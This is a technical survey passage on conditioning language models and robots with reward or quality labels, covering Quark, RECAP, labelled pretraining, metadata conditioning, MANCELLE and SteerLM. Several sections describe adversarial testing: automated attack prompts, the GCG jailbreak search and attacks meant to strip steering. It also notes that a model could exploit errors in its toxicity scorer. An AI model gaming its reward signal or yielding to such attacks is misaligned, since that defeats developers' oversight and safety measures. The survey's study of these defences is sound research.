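For the toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations from language models. They trained the large version of GPT-2 on 85,000 of them with five quantiles. The reward came from Perspective, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. Each model then wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 nontoxic prompts, and the team counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. They repeated the test on story-writing prompts, which the model had not trained on.

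| Model | Toxic output in 25 samples | Same, on story prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 0.610 | 11.31 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.156 | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.048 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.018 | 12.47 |

Perplexity here measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, so lower perplexity means more fluent text. DExperts steers the model's word choice with two helper models, one of them trained to be toxic, without changing the model itself. It was the best of the older methods on the main test, but it reduced fluency far more than either PPO or Quark did.

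Quark's lead over PPO is much less certain than its lead over GPT-2. The gap on the main test is 90 prompts in 10,000, which is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts but could come from random variation between training runs. Lu and colleagues reported no error bars because they lacked the resources for enough repeat runs. They also wrote the PPO baseline themselves. Perspective supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so a model that had learned to exploit its errors would have scored well.

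The human ratings are a partial check on that. Three raters compared each pair of outputs, on 100 prompts from each set. On the toxicity prompts, they rated Quark's text less toxic than PPO's 12% of the time and more toxic 12% of the time, though the paper describes Quark as rated less toxic than every baseline. They rated Quark more fluent on those prompts, by 28% to 18%, and less toxic on the story prompts, by 15% to 8%.

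The sentiment experiment had the same design. The model had to continue a negative opening in a positive way, or the reverse, and a small sentiment classifier supplied the reward. GPT-2 never continued the negative test prompts positively, while PPO did so 43% of the time and Quark 47%. When the goal was to turn positive prompts negative, GPT-2 stayed positive on 99% of them, PPO on 32% and Quark on 28%. Both experiments took about 100 GPU-hours, which was little compute even for 2022.

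Repetition was a harder test for reward tokens, which were compared with a method designed to reduce it. GPT-2 tends to get stuck in loops when it always picks the most probable next word. Lu and colleagues took a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles and rewarded it for using many different sequences of two, three and four words, with eight reward quantiles. The share of repeated two-word sequences fell from 69% to 40%. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of words that would repeat, reduced it to 24%. The two methods together reached 19%, and human raters gave the combination 3.87 out of 5 overall, against 3.00 for unlikelihood training alone and 4.07 for the real Wikipedia text. Reward tokens are therefore an indirect way to fix a fault that developers can penalize directly in the training loss. Developers can't do that for toxicity, because the scorer only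 rates finished text.

### What each part of the loop contributes

Lu and colleagues then changed one or two parts of Quark at a time and repeated the toxicity experiment on a validation set. "Average maximum" is the highest toxicity score among the 25 samples, averaged over prompts. "Diversity" is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

| New samples come from | Training uses | Toxic output in 25 | Average maximum | Perplexity | Diversity |
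|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token (Quark) | all quantiles | 0.035 | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| Random tokens | all quantiles | 0.109 | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.80 |
| Original model | all quantiles | 0.183 | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.78 |
| Top token | best quantile | 0.014 | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| Model without tokens | best quantile | 0.146 | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.73 |

The run that kept sampling from the original model is the most useful one for judging the loop, because it used reward tokens and plenty of data but trained only on text that GPT-2 writes unaided. Its chance of producing a toxic output was 0.183, compared with roughly 0.5 for GPT-2 on the test prompts and 0.035 for the full loop. Conditional training on a fixed source therefore accounted for much of the reduction, and fresh samples from the improving model cut the remaining toxicity by four-fifths.

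Training on only the best quantile lowered toxicity further, but it nearly halved diversity and raised perplexity by more than 70%. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the few samples in that quantile. Including samples from the worse quantiles seems to preserve the model's ability to write a wide range of text without teaching it to imitate those samples after the top reward token.

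The run in the last row resembles filtered fine-tuning, since it trains on the best samples and uses no tokens. The run in the row above differs only in having a token. Every training example carries the same token, so the token provides no information about quality and should make almost no difference. Yet the run with the token was a tenth as toxic and far less diverse, and the paper doesn't explain why. Until someone does, neither row is good evidence about filtering.

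The KL penalty had only a small effect. Removing it left toxicity almost unchanged, at 0.031, and raised perplexity from 12.72 to 13.29. An approximate penalty computed only from the sampled tokens, as is usual in PPO, gave slightly higher toxicity and perplexity than no penalty. Increasing the penalty's weight, β, improved fluency somewhat but made toxicity a little worse.

Using more quantiles had the opposite effect. A narrower top band has a higher average reward, so toxicity fell, but the model moved further from GPT-2 and wrote slightly worse text. Sampling new text more often, with total training held fixed, reduced toxicity and increased diversity. Perplexity improved at first and then got worse, probably because a bigger pool is harder to overfit but the effect of optimizing for reward eventually outweighs that benefit.

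### Labels for robot actions

The most ambitious use of the idea so far is in robotics. The company Physical Intelligence builds vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) described RECAP, a method that improves such a model from its own attempts at a job. The reward label is plain text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", placed in the model's input just before the actions.

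To assign the label, a separate network of about 670 million parameters looks at the scene and predicts how many steps remain until the robot finishes, with a large penalty if it expects failure. Before rescaling, the advantage during training on a particular job is

```
predicted steps left now − predicted steps left 50 steps later − 50
```

If the prediction falls from 1,000 to 900 over those 50 steps, the robot has gained time and the advantage is +50. If the robot crumples the shirt and the prediction rises to 1,040, the advantage is −90.

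This label avoids much of the difficulty of using whole-episode rewards on long tasks. A good grasp can still get "positive" if the attempt later fails, and a clumsy one can get "negative" even if the attempt succeeds, so the model can learn good openings and good endings from different attempts. Luck also affects the label less because the predictions average over many recorded attempts, although chance events within the 50 steps still have an effect. The drawback is that RECAP needs a value network.

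Amin and colleagues set the cutoff separately for each job rather than at zero, usually so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had taught a reliable but slow technique, they allowed only about 10%, which favored speed. They also left the label out of 30% of training examples so that they could use guidance. In the notation used earlier, they found λ between 0.5 and 1.5 useful in some cases. Higher values made the arms move too aggressively, so they relied mainly on the cutoff to control how selective the label was.

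In each round of data collection, the robot attempts the job, sometimes with a human operator who can take over to correct mistakes. People judge whether each attempt succeeded. The team then retrains the value network on everything collected so far, relabels the data and fine-tunes the robot's model again. The team labels every human correction "positive", whatever its estimated advantage, because it assumes the expert knows better. Espresso making took one round, with 414 unaided attempts and 429 with corrections.

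Quark keeps training the same model each round, while RECAP returns to the original pretrained model and fine-tunes it on the enlarged, relabeled dataset, which the team found useful for avoiding drift. One RECAP round takes an average of about 200 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, according to the version presented at a robotics conference in July 2026 (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2026), but robot time is scarcer than compute.

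When making espresso and folding varied laundry, the robots finished more than twice as many jobs per hour as they had before learning from their own attempts, and they failed about half as often. When assembling cardboard boxes, the robot's output per hour fell after the first round of learning and doubled in the second. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where it had usually failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. The paper presents this as learning without human corrections, but the appendix of the 2025 version lists 658 correction episodes among the data collected for the test.

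The team also compared RECAP with PPO and advantage-weighted regression, using the same data on T-shirts and shorts for all three. Advantage-weighted regression imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. RECAP folded far more items per hour than either other method, which both improved little, if at all, on the model RECAP started from. Weighted regression targets the exponential formula, which is better in theory than a hard band, but in practice it gives most of the data very little weight. The robot trained with it succeeded fairly often but worked slowly.

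The comparison put PPO at a disadvantage. PPO works best with fresh samples every few updates, but here it had to learn from a fixed batch. It also needs the probability of each action, which this kind of model can't calculate exactly, so the team used an approximation. They also limited PPO to very small changes to keep training stable. Both methods compared with RECAP started from a model that had never seen advantage labels in pretraining, while RECAP's had. The result is good evidence that labels suit a large robot model with a few hundred new attempts per round, but it provides little evidence about PPO on a chatbot, where fresh samples are easy to generate and probabilities can be calculated exactly.

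The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that working in batches also lets developers test each new version on the robot before the next round begins, to check whether an improvement lasts outside the training data.

### Reward tokens inside reinforcement learning

The recent language-model method most similar to Quark's loop uses written praise instead of a token for conditioning. Luo and colleagues first train a model on responses with feedback attached, then repeatedly ask it for responses that would earn positive feedback and train on what it writes. The number of updates between rounds is adjustable, so the model can train on nearly fresh or somewhat stale samples.

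*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) combines reward tokens with reinforcement learning to train agents that call software tools over several turns. GRPO compares each attempt with a group of attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. This happens often after fine-tuning on perfect demonstrations, because the model then does nearly the same thing every time. For example, a model that solves a task 99% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it in eight out of eight attempts.

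Their remedy first trains the model on successful and failed attempts, with a high-reward or low-reward token before each of the model's turns. Then, during GRPO, each attempt in a group gets one of the two tokens at random. If both tokens are equally likely and the low-reward token cuts the success rate from 99% to 30%, all eight attempts in a group succeed only about 3% of the time. GRPO learns from the contrast between attempts in a group, so deliberately poor attempts are useful. In Quark, sampling with random tokens made the results much worse, because the loop depended on finding the best text it could. When the agent is in use, it always gets the high-reward token.

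On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 85% of tasks with the full method, compared with 48.75% after ordinary fine-tuning followed by ordinary GRPO. Most of that gain came from labeled fine-tuning, which reached 73.75% when followed by ordinary GRPO. Labeled fine-tuning accounted for an even larger share of the gain with LLaMA-3.1-8B, which scored 35% with the ordinary recipe, 46.25% with labeled fine-tuning and 48.75% with the full method. The reported percentages fit a test set of 80 tasks, so using tokens in the reinforcement learning as well added nine solved tasks for Qwen and two for LLaMA.

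Zhong and colleagues attribute the gains to greater contrast within groups. They measure contrast as the gap between the best and worst attempts in a group after normalization, and late in training this gap was only slightly larger with random tokens (3.58) than without them (3.46). Their guarantee that some contrast will remain also assumes that the two tokens lead to different success rates. If the model fails every attempt at a task with both tokens, every reward in the group is still zero.

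## Quality labels during pretraining

Quark and RC-GRPO add reward tokens to a model that has finished pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from billions of words of web text and code. By then the model has learned to write insults as readily as anything else. Korbak and colleagues add the labels during pretraining instead. Their method replaces ordinary pretraining, but the model still has to learn to act as an assistant, so a developer could still run RLHF afterwards.

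### A good or bad token before every sentence

The method adds some preparation to ordinary pretraining:

1. Cut each document into sentences, or into lines if it is code.
2. Score every segment with an automatic scorer.
3. Put a "good" token before each segment that reaches a threshold and a "bad" token before each of the others.
4. Train a new model on the result with the usual next-token loss.
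5. To generate text, start with the "good" token.

With the two tokens written out as words, a training document might look like this:

```
good | The council met on Tuesday. bad | The mayor is a moron. good | It adjourned at nine.
```

The team left about 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability. When generating text for two of their three tasks, they also prevented the model from producing either label token after the initial "good". That one token therefore had to influence the whole passage, although nearly every sentence in training had its own token.

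The tasks were to avoid offensive text, to avoid personal information such as names and email addresses, and to write Python that follows the official style guide. A classifier called Detoxify scored toxicity, and simpler programs counted pieces of personal information and style violations. The toxicity threshold was so strict that only about 5% of sentences counted as good, so most of the sentences labeled "bad" were ordinary text.

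Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways to use the same scores:

- Filtering drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest until the token budget runs out.
- Unlikelihood training raises the probability of tokens in good segments and lowers it in bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's loss by exp(reward/β), so better segments count for more.
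- Advantage-weighted regression, one of RECAP's rivals, uses the advantage in place of the reward.

### The 2023 results

The models were tiny even for 2023, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion training tokens. Across 4,096 samples from each model, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. The conditional training score was still falling when training ended. The same classifier produced the training labels and the test scores, as Perspective did in the Quark experiments.

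Filtering was the next best method after conditional training and beat it on code style, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. The two weighted methods barely reduced the bad scores, probably because their weights penalized bad text too little. The toxicity reward ran from −1 to 0, and the reported setting for reward-weighted regression was β = 1, so a sentence scored as certainly toxic still counted 37% as much as a clean one.

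Conditional training lowered scores on language tasks only slightly. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the model conditionally trained on toxicity labels averaged 71.4 after fine-tuning, compared with 72.1 for the ordinarily pretrained model, a difference within the noise. On HumanEval, which checks whether generated Python functions pass tests, the feedback methods fell further behind ordinary pretraining than they did on language tasks, and conditional training did no better than filtering or either weighted method. The code label was based on tidy layout, which has little to do with whether a program works.

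The team then used InstructGPT to attack the models over ten rounds, each time giving it some of the most effective prompts so far and having it write new ones. On toxicity and personal information, conditional training kept the average score up to ten times lower than ordinary pretraining did, but the score was still rising and had not clearly leveled off by the tenth round. Despite the lower average, the most damaging personal-information prompt listed for the conditionally trained model, a row of five email addresses, scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the worst one listed for the ordinary model.

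Korbak and colleagues tested whether labels could be introduced later by training models normally for the first half or nine-tenths of training and using labels only for the rest. On personal information, models trained with labels from the start scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when labels were used for the second half and 0.0023 when they were used for the last tenth. A model trained with labels from the start took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a late-labelled model reached after one.

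The late models also saw less labelled text, so this comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Adding two new tokens to a trained model also made it noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter run. However, a tenth of the total training is far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning, which favoured the late labels.

The experiment doesn't compare labels with well-tuned RLHF. The team tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the ordinary models, but left it out because it wasn't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of tuning, and a failed attempt on a 124-million-parameter model is weak evidence of what a well-tuned one would achieve.

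### A tag for unsafe passages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scaled labelled pretraining to 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens and changed the label's role. They scored web text for safety and used a single label, a warning tag. They inserted copies of the tag at random positions only in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of each passage's length. Because the tag appears inside the passage, the model learns to predict it, so the tag's probability becomes a running estimate of how unsafe the text looks.

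No top label goes into the prompt. Instead, a procedure called Safe Beam Search uses the estimate to choose among several unfinished responses, known as beams. At each step it does the following:

1. Extend every beam with each of its most probable next tokens.
2. For each extended beam, compute the probability that the warning tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
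4. From the rest, keep the beams that the model considers most probable as text.

In a model that had learned the pattern perfectly, the tag's probability would be roughly 5% of the probability that the passage is unsafe. This probability should fall as a response grows, because a long stretch without a tag is evidence of safety. An unsafe training passage had only an 8% chance of containing no tag in its first 50 tokens. Safe Beam Search avoids this problem by ranking beams of equal length, since the missing tags count equally in favour of all of them. However, it always discards half the beams, even when all of them are harmless, and keeps the rest even when all of them are harmful.

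Besides adding the tag, Maini and colleagues rewrote moderately unsafe pages to explain their risks, turned the worst pages into conversations in which the request is refused, and added lessons on why such requests are harmful. They tested each mixture after instruction tuning and a further round of training on school math problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

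| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with the tag and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

The second row supports Korbak and colleagues' case against filtering, since a model trained without unsafe text handled harmful requests worse. Changes to the data lowered the rate by 18.8 points, and the tag and beam search together lowered it by another 11.6. Because the last row adds both at once, and beam search also changes how the model picks words, the tag's separate effect can't be determined from that row.

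When the team added the tag only during instruction tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 8% with the tag in pretraining. Part of this gap probably comes from other differences in training, because the late-tag model came from standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons. Compared with the matching untagged models in the table, the late tag lowered the success rate by about 9 points from 38.8%, and the early tag lowered it by about 12 points from 20%. Early tagging still looks better, especially in proportion, but by much less than a factor of four. Tags at 5% of positions worked better than at 3% or 10%.

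### When to start labelling

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same model size and token budget to compare introducing the rewritten pages, refusals and tags together at the beginning, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, the model saw only safe text. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

The best time to start tagging depended on how the model generated its answers. With Safe Beam Search, tagging from the beginning gave the safest models after pretraining, instruction tuning and further training on math. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the tag's probability, starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the best base and instruction-tuned models, and starting at around 20% was best after the math training. Early tagging also made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart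 from the model's internal activity. It seems that the search needs an accurate estimate of danger, which the model needs a lot of training to form.

The exception was GCG, an attack program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. Safe Beam Search resisted it better in models whose tagging had started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. With earlier tagging, models using the search also refused slightly more harmless requests, though the answers they did give were more often helpful.

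These results are consistent with the 2023 ones because the late models in the two experiments were first trained on different text. Korbak and colleagues' late models started with raw web text, including insults and personal details, while Sam and colleagues' started with safe text and saw nothing harmful until the labels were introduced. The 2023 experiment suggests that labels work poorly as a later correction to a model that has already learned from bad text. The newer one suggests that labels can be introduced late if the bad text is also held back until then. Models that started later also saw less of the special data, but Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't simply rise with the amount.

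### Labels for the source of a text

Scoring a whole corpus takes a lot of compute, but most web text already comes with a label, the address of the site it came from. CTRL used addresses to control what a model wrote. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) used them to make a model learn faster. Its method, MeCo, puts the site's name before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so the finished model also works without labels.

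The average score on ten benchmarks rose from 55.7 to 56.7 for a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens. Ordinary pretraining needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. Scores improved at every model size tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, but each result comes from a single run and a one-point gain is small.

Without the final unlabelled stretch, a model that had seen a label on every document scored only 50.3 when tested without labels. Mixing in 10% unlabelled text throughout training gave 56.4, nearly as good as saving it for the end. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) helps explain the drop. In its experiments with artificial languages, training with labels made a model worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, though with a longer prompt it did as well as a model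 trained without labels. When the label is always provided, the model gets little training in inferring it from the text.

The meaning of the label made no difference to the speed-up. When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, the average score was still 56.7. Grouping documents by source was enough, so the speed-up doesn't show that the model had learned which sites are good.

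The site's name does matter for steering, however, and the label still worked after the unlabelled stretch of training. The model's text was several times less toxic with Wikipedia's address in front than with no address. On a common-sense test without worked examples, the model scored 60.9 with a trivia site's address and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. But a site's name is only a rough substitute for a reward label, because Wikipedia's address also steers the model toward an encyclopedia's tone, whether or not the user wants one.

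Actual quality scores may help training too. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tested URLs, topics and a score from 0 to 5 for educational value, and reported that the model's predictions improved faster with URLs. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that placing finely graded quality scores before the text also speeds up training, and helps more than coarse scores do. It left open whether such labels improve a model after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining.

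### A channel the prompt cannot write to

A label in the text competes with everything else in the text. In Korbak and colleagues' attacks, the "good" token came first and the hostile prompt second, a combination that the model had rarely if ever seen in training. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trace the problem to what an ordinary language model has to guess. Let f be a hidden property of a text, such as the site it came from. Then

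```
p(next token | text) = Σ over f of p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)
```

The last factor is the model's belief about f, and Castillo and colleagues argue that it belongs to "whoever writes the context". Suppose the next word is a swearword 0.01% of the time in an encyclopedia and 1% of the time on a forum. If the text so far puts the belief in "encyclopedia" at 99%, the chance of a swearword is about 0.02%. If a few forum-like sentences then raise the belief in "forum" to 95%, the chance rises to 0.95%, nearly fifty times as much. If the operator sets f to "encyclopedia", the belief drops out of the formula and the chance stays at 0.01%.

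This example assumes that the text affects the next word only through f. In general, the first factor also depends on the text, so a hostile prompt can still do some harm under a fixed label. A label also helps only while it applies, and in the 2023 experiments the model largely went back to guessing from the text after the first sentence.

Castillo and colleagues built two models, MANCELLE-3B and MANCELLE-400M, that receive their labels separately. To label the training text, they cut it into segments of about 256 tokens and ran each segment through Google's Gemma 3. A sparse autoencoder then broke Gemma's internal activity into 65,536 features, many of which respond to one recognizable idea. The team discarded the unclear features and merged those that overlapped, which left 844 units for the larger model. Each segment's label lists about a dozen units that are present and about a dozen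 that are absent.

An encoder network processes these labels, and a decoder network writes the text. The decoder can use the encoder's output at every layer, but no information flows back, so nothing in a prompt can change what the encoder computes from a given label. The team also cut the text at 15% of the segment boundaries and joined the pieces to continuations from other documents. The text before one of these joins is a poor predictor of what comes next, so the decoder has to rely on the label.

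Their appendix works out how strongly training encourages this. Using a label can lower the model's loss by at most the information the label adds to the preceding text. If 5% of sentences are good, a good-or-bad token carries at most 0.2 nats per sentence, or less than 0.01 per token for a 25-token sentence. A label that picks 12 units out of 844 can carry up to 61 nats per segment, or about 0.24 per token. These are upper limits, since the preceding text already reveals part of the label, but they suggest why a model might attend far more to the 12-unit label.

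When nobody sets the label, the model predicts the units for the next segment and conditions on its own prediction. The prompt affects this prediction, so it regains some influence. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to exploit this, but they expect it would require access to the model's internals.

The team tested steering with a benchmark of concepts such as rental services or loans and mortgages. The operator sets the units from example texts or a one-sentence description, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. Unlike reward labels, these concepts describe a text's topic rather than its quality, and strong steering towards a topic can ruin an answer. With the label set firmly to loans and mortgages, MANCELLE-3B attributed the price of Kobe beef to its "high liquidity premiums in international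 real estate marketplaces".

To test robustness, the team added text to the instruction to try to make the concept disappear while keeping the answer fluent. In one attack, a language model proposed up to eight such additions for each concept. In another, the team trained an attacker with reinforcement learning. The baselines in the last two rows of this table are versions of Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, fine-tuned to follow steering signals in the prompt.

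| Steering method | Concept score kept after eight proposals | Concepts lost to the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, units set from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| MANCELLE-3B, units set from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, written instruction | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, list of the same kind of units | 73% | 11 of 33 |

Stronger models with ordinary prompting did much worse. After eight proposals, Qwen2.5-3B kept 26% of its concept score and SmolLM3-3B kept 19%. Before any attack, however, the Pythia model with written instructions followed the concept more closely than MANCELLE-3B did.

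The last row is the most relevant to the timing of labels. The Pythia model in that row learned its labels during fine-tuning, in the style of SteerLM, and received them as part of the prompt. In a harsher attack, the attacker directly controlled four artificial input tokens. MANCELLE-3B kept 81% of its concept score, while the two Pythia models kept between 33% and 42%. But the models also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so timing may explain only part of the gap.

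The smaller model, MANCELLE-400M, has a fairer baseline. It has 412 million parameters, and the team compared it with an ordinary 399-million-parameter model trained on the same data. At its best setting, MANCELLE-400M scored 1.51 out of 2 for concepts. The baseline scored 0.76 with prompting and 0.93 with a separate fine-tuning run for each concept, though its answers were slightly more fluent. One method of editing the baseline's internal activity reached 1.43, but only by turning the text into gibberish. After the attacks, MANCELLE-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50 with units set from examples, while no method on the baseline scored above 0.83.

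The result shows that labels and architecture together make a large difference when the data is the same. But the baseline had no labels in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separate channel. A natural third model to compare would be one trained on the same 844 units, written into the text like Korbak and colleagues' tokens.

The protection is also limited to the prompt. Someone who can edit the model's internal activity can weaken the steering about as easily as in other models. An operator can steer the model away from a concept by reversing the signal for it, but describing the concept's absence in words made the model write about it even more.

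### Costs and scale

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running it without training takes about two. Scoring the whole corpus once with a scorer of S parameters therefore takes about S/(3N) times as much compute as training a model of N parameters on it for one pass. Maini and colleagues used a scorer with 7 billion parameters for a model with 1.7 billion, so by this rule scoring took about 1.4 times as much compute as training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the same scorer would add about 2%. The extra compute is thus mostly a problem for small experiments, and developers can reuse the scores, as Korbak and colleagues point out.

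Richer labels take more compute to produce. Gao and colleagues had a language model write a topic for every document, which took about 1,500 GPU-hours, as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Labelling took only 5–10% of Castillo and colleagues' compute because they labelled 54 billion tokens and trained on them nearly ten times. They estimate that labelling enough text to train without repetition would take about half as much compute as the training itself. They also attribute MANCELLE-3B's slightly lower scores on several standard benchmarks to the repetition. For example, it scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Pythia scored 38.6%.

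Committing early to a set of labels may be the more serious problem. Quark re-sorts its samples in every round, and an RLHF team that changes its mind can train a new reward model on the same base model. A pretraining team that finds its toxicity classifier was biased against some dialect has to relabel the corpus and start again, or correct the model with the kind of late training it had hoped to avoid. The 844 units partly address this because they describe the text without ranking it, so developers can decide later what to ask for. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), as Castillo and colleagues describe it, adds first-person reflections to the training documents to give the model one particular character, which commits the developer to even more in advance.

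Developers can also optimize for quality during pretraining without labels. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) has the model write several continuations, then uses an online form of DPO to train it on comparisons of their quality, factual accuracy and safety. This makes pretraining online, so it takes extra compute to generate the continuations.

All the detailed evidence for labelled pretraining comes from small models. The largest models tested had 124 million parameters for good and bad tokens, 1.7 billion for the warning tag, 3 billion for the semantic units and 8 billion for site addresses. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, continued training existing models of up to 20 billion parameters on tagged documents, but offered only toy examples. Google reported using control tokens to reduce toxicity in PaLM 2, a large commercial model. According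 to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on open training data, Google gave too few details for anyone to reproduce the method.

These experiments also did not put the models through modern post-training. Maini, Sam, Castillo and their colleagues stopped at supervised fine-tuning, and Gao and colleagues did no post-training. In Maini and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning with safety examples reduced successful attacks to nearly zero for every model, including the one pretrained on raw text. Differences between the models appeared only after the further training on math. Full RLHF might likewise hide or erode the benefit of early labels.

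## Fine-tuning on several rated attributes

SteerLM adds its labels during supervised fine-tuning, when a pretrained model learns to answer as an assistant. A single score doesn't show whether an answer is correct but tedious or funny but wrong. SteerLM uses a string of ratings instead, so an operator can ask for more humor without also asking for more toxicity.

### How SteerLM works

Dong and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, began with Open Assistant, a public collection of 48,800 conversations with human ratings for each response. They kept seven of the thirteen ratings and converted each to a whole number from 0 to 9. The first six ratings in one of their strings are:

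```
quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5
```

The seventh, for inappropriate content, is also 0.

The method has four steps:

1. Train a predictor. A language model reads a prompt and a response, and learns to write the string of ratings that belongs to them.
2. Relabel the data. The predictor writes a new string for every response in Open Assistant. It also rates about 349,000 conversations from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that came without such ratings.
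3. Fine-tune. A fresh copy of the base model trains on each prompt, followed by the string and then the response.
4. Train again on the model's own answers. The model answers the training prompts with strings that ask for quality 9, the predictor rates the answers, and the model trains on them with the ratings they received.

The predictor and the final model are trained on nearly the same text in a different order. The predictor learns p(label | x, y) and the final model learns p(y | x, label), where x is the prompt and y is the response.

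Relabeling data that already had human ratings is useful because crowd raters misread instructions and some are stricter than others. The predictor is trained on all their ratings, so its own are closer to what a typical rater would give.

Step 4 is hindsight labelling. The team listed every combination of ratings in the data that included a quality rating of 9, and requested combinations from that list.

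The finished model responds to individual ratings. When the team asked for a good way to spend a day, the model listed activities if humor was set low and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" if humor was set to 9. Raising the toxicity rating made its answers more toxic. The ratings can also override a plain request. When asked to tell a joke with humor at 6 or below, the model replied that it didn't know any.

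### Labels or filtering

To find out what each step contributed, Dong and colleagues trained several versions of a 43-billion-parameter model and gave each the same 80 questions. They set the requested ratings to 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 10 alongside ChatGPT-3.5's answer to the same question.

| Training | Model's points | ChatGPT-3.5's points | Ratio |
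|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant, no labels | 528.5 | 663.5 | 79.7% |
| With human ratings as labels | 619.5 | 644.0 | 96.2% |
| Only the 3,400 best samples, with human ratings | 634.75 | 646.75 | 98.1% |
| With predicted ratings | 649.75 | 632.5 | 102.7% |
| With two more datasets | 646.0 | 623.25 | 103.7% |
| With training on its own answers | 655.75 | 629.25 | 104.2% |

Adding labels to the same conversations raised the ratio by 16.5 points. But a model trained on all the conversations without labels is a weak baseline, because it learns to imitate the bad responses along with the good ones.

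Training on only the best samples is a harder test. In the 98.1% run, every sample had the top human rating for quality, so the model couldn't learn to tell good from bad using the quality label. The run was close to pure filtering, though the other ratings still varied. It did slightly better than training with labels on the whole collection.

Dong and colleagues attribute the next 4.6 points to the predicted ratings. If that run went back to the whole collection, as the final model did, it should be compared with the 96.2% run, which makes the gain 6.5 points. Either way, better ratings helped more than keeping the poor responses did. A useful next experiment would be to train only on the responses with the highest predicted quality. Without it, the ablation shows that training with labels works better than indiscriminate imitation, but not that it works better than good filtering.

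Guanaco 65B provides a rough comparison with SteerLM. Its developers also used Open Assistant, but trained on only the top-rated response at each point in a conversation. Guanaco scored 102.4%, almost the same as SteerLM's 102.7% before the extra datasets were added. Guanaco started from a larger base model that had been trained on more text, so the similar scores favor SteerLM.

The last two gains in the table are too small to mean much. ChatGPT-3.5's points vary from row to row because GPT-4 scores the two answers together. Adding two datasets lowered the SteerLM model's points, and its ratio rose only because ChatGPT-3.5 lost more.

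Length is a bigger worry, because GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers and the final model's answers averaged 1,906 characters, against 1,193 for ChatGPT-3.5. Of the eight models the paper compares, the seven other than ChatGPT-3.5 rank in the same order by score as by length, except that two adjacent models swap places.

To address this, the team ran a blind test in which twelve university-educated volunteers ranked the answers of three models. SteerLM again came first, with an expected win rate of 59% against ChatGPT-3.5, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the judge. This suggests GPT-4's bias toward long answers explains only part of the lead. But the error ranges of the human ratings overlap, and people may also prefer long answers. None of the seven ratings measured length, so an operator could not ask for a good short answer.

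### SteerLM 2.0 and the missing check

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) addressed a flaw in the original method, which doesn't force the model's answers to have the ratings that the operator requested. The next-token loss trains the model on existing responses with their correct labels. If the model answers a request for a 9 with text that merits a 7, step 4 labels that text 7, and the loss doesn't penalize the model for missing the requested rating.

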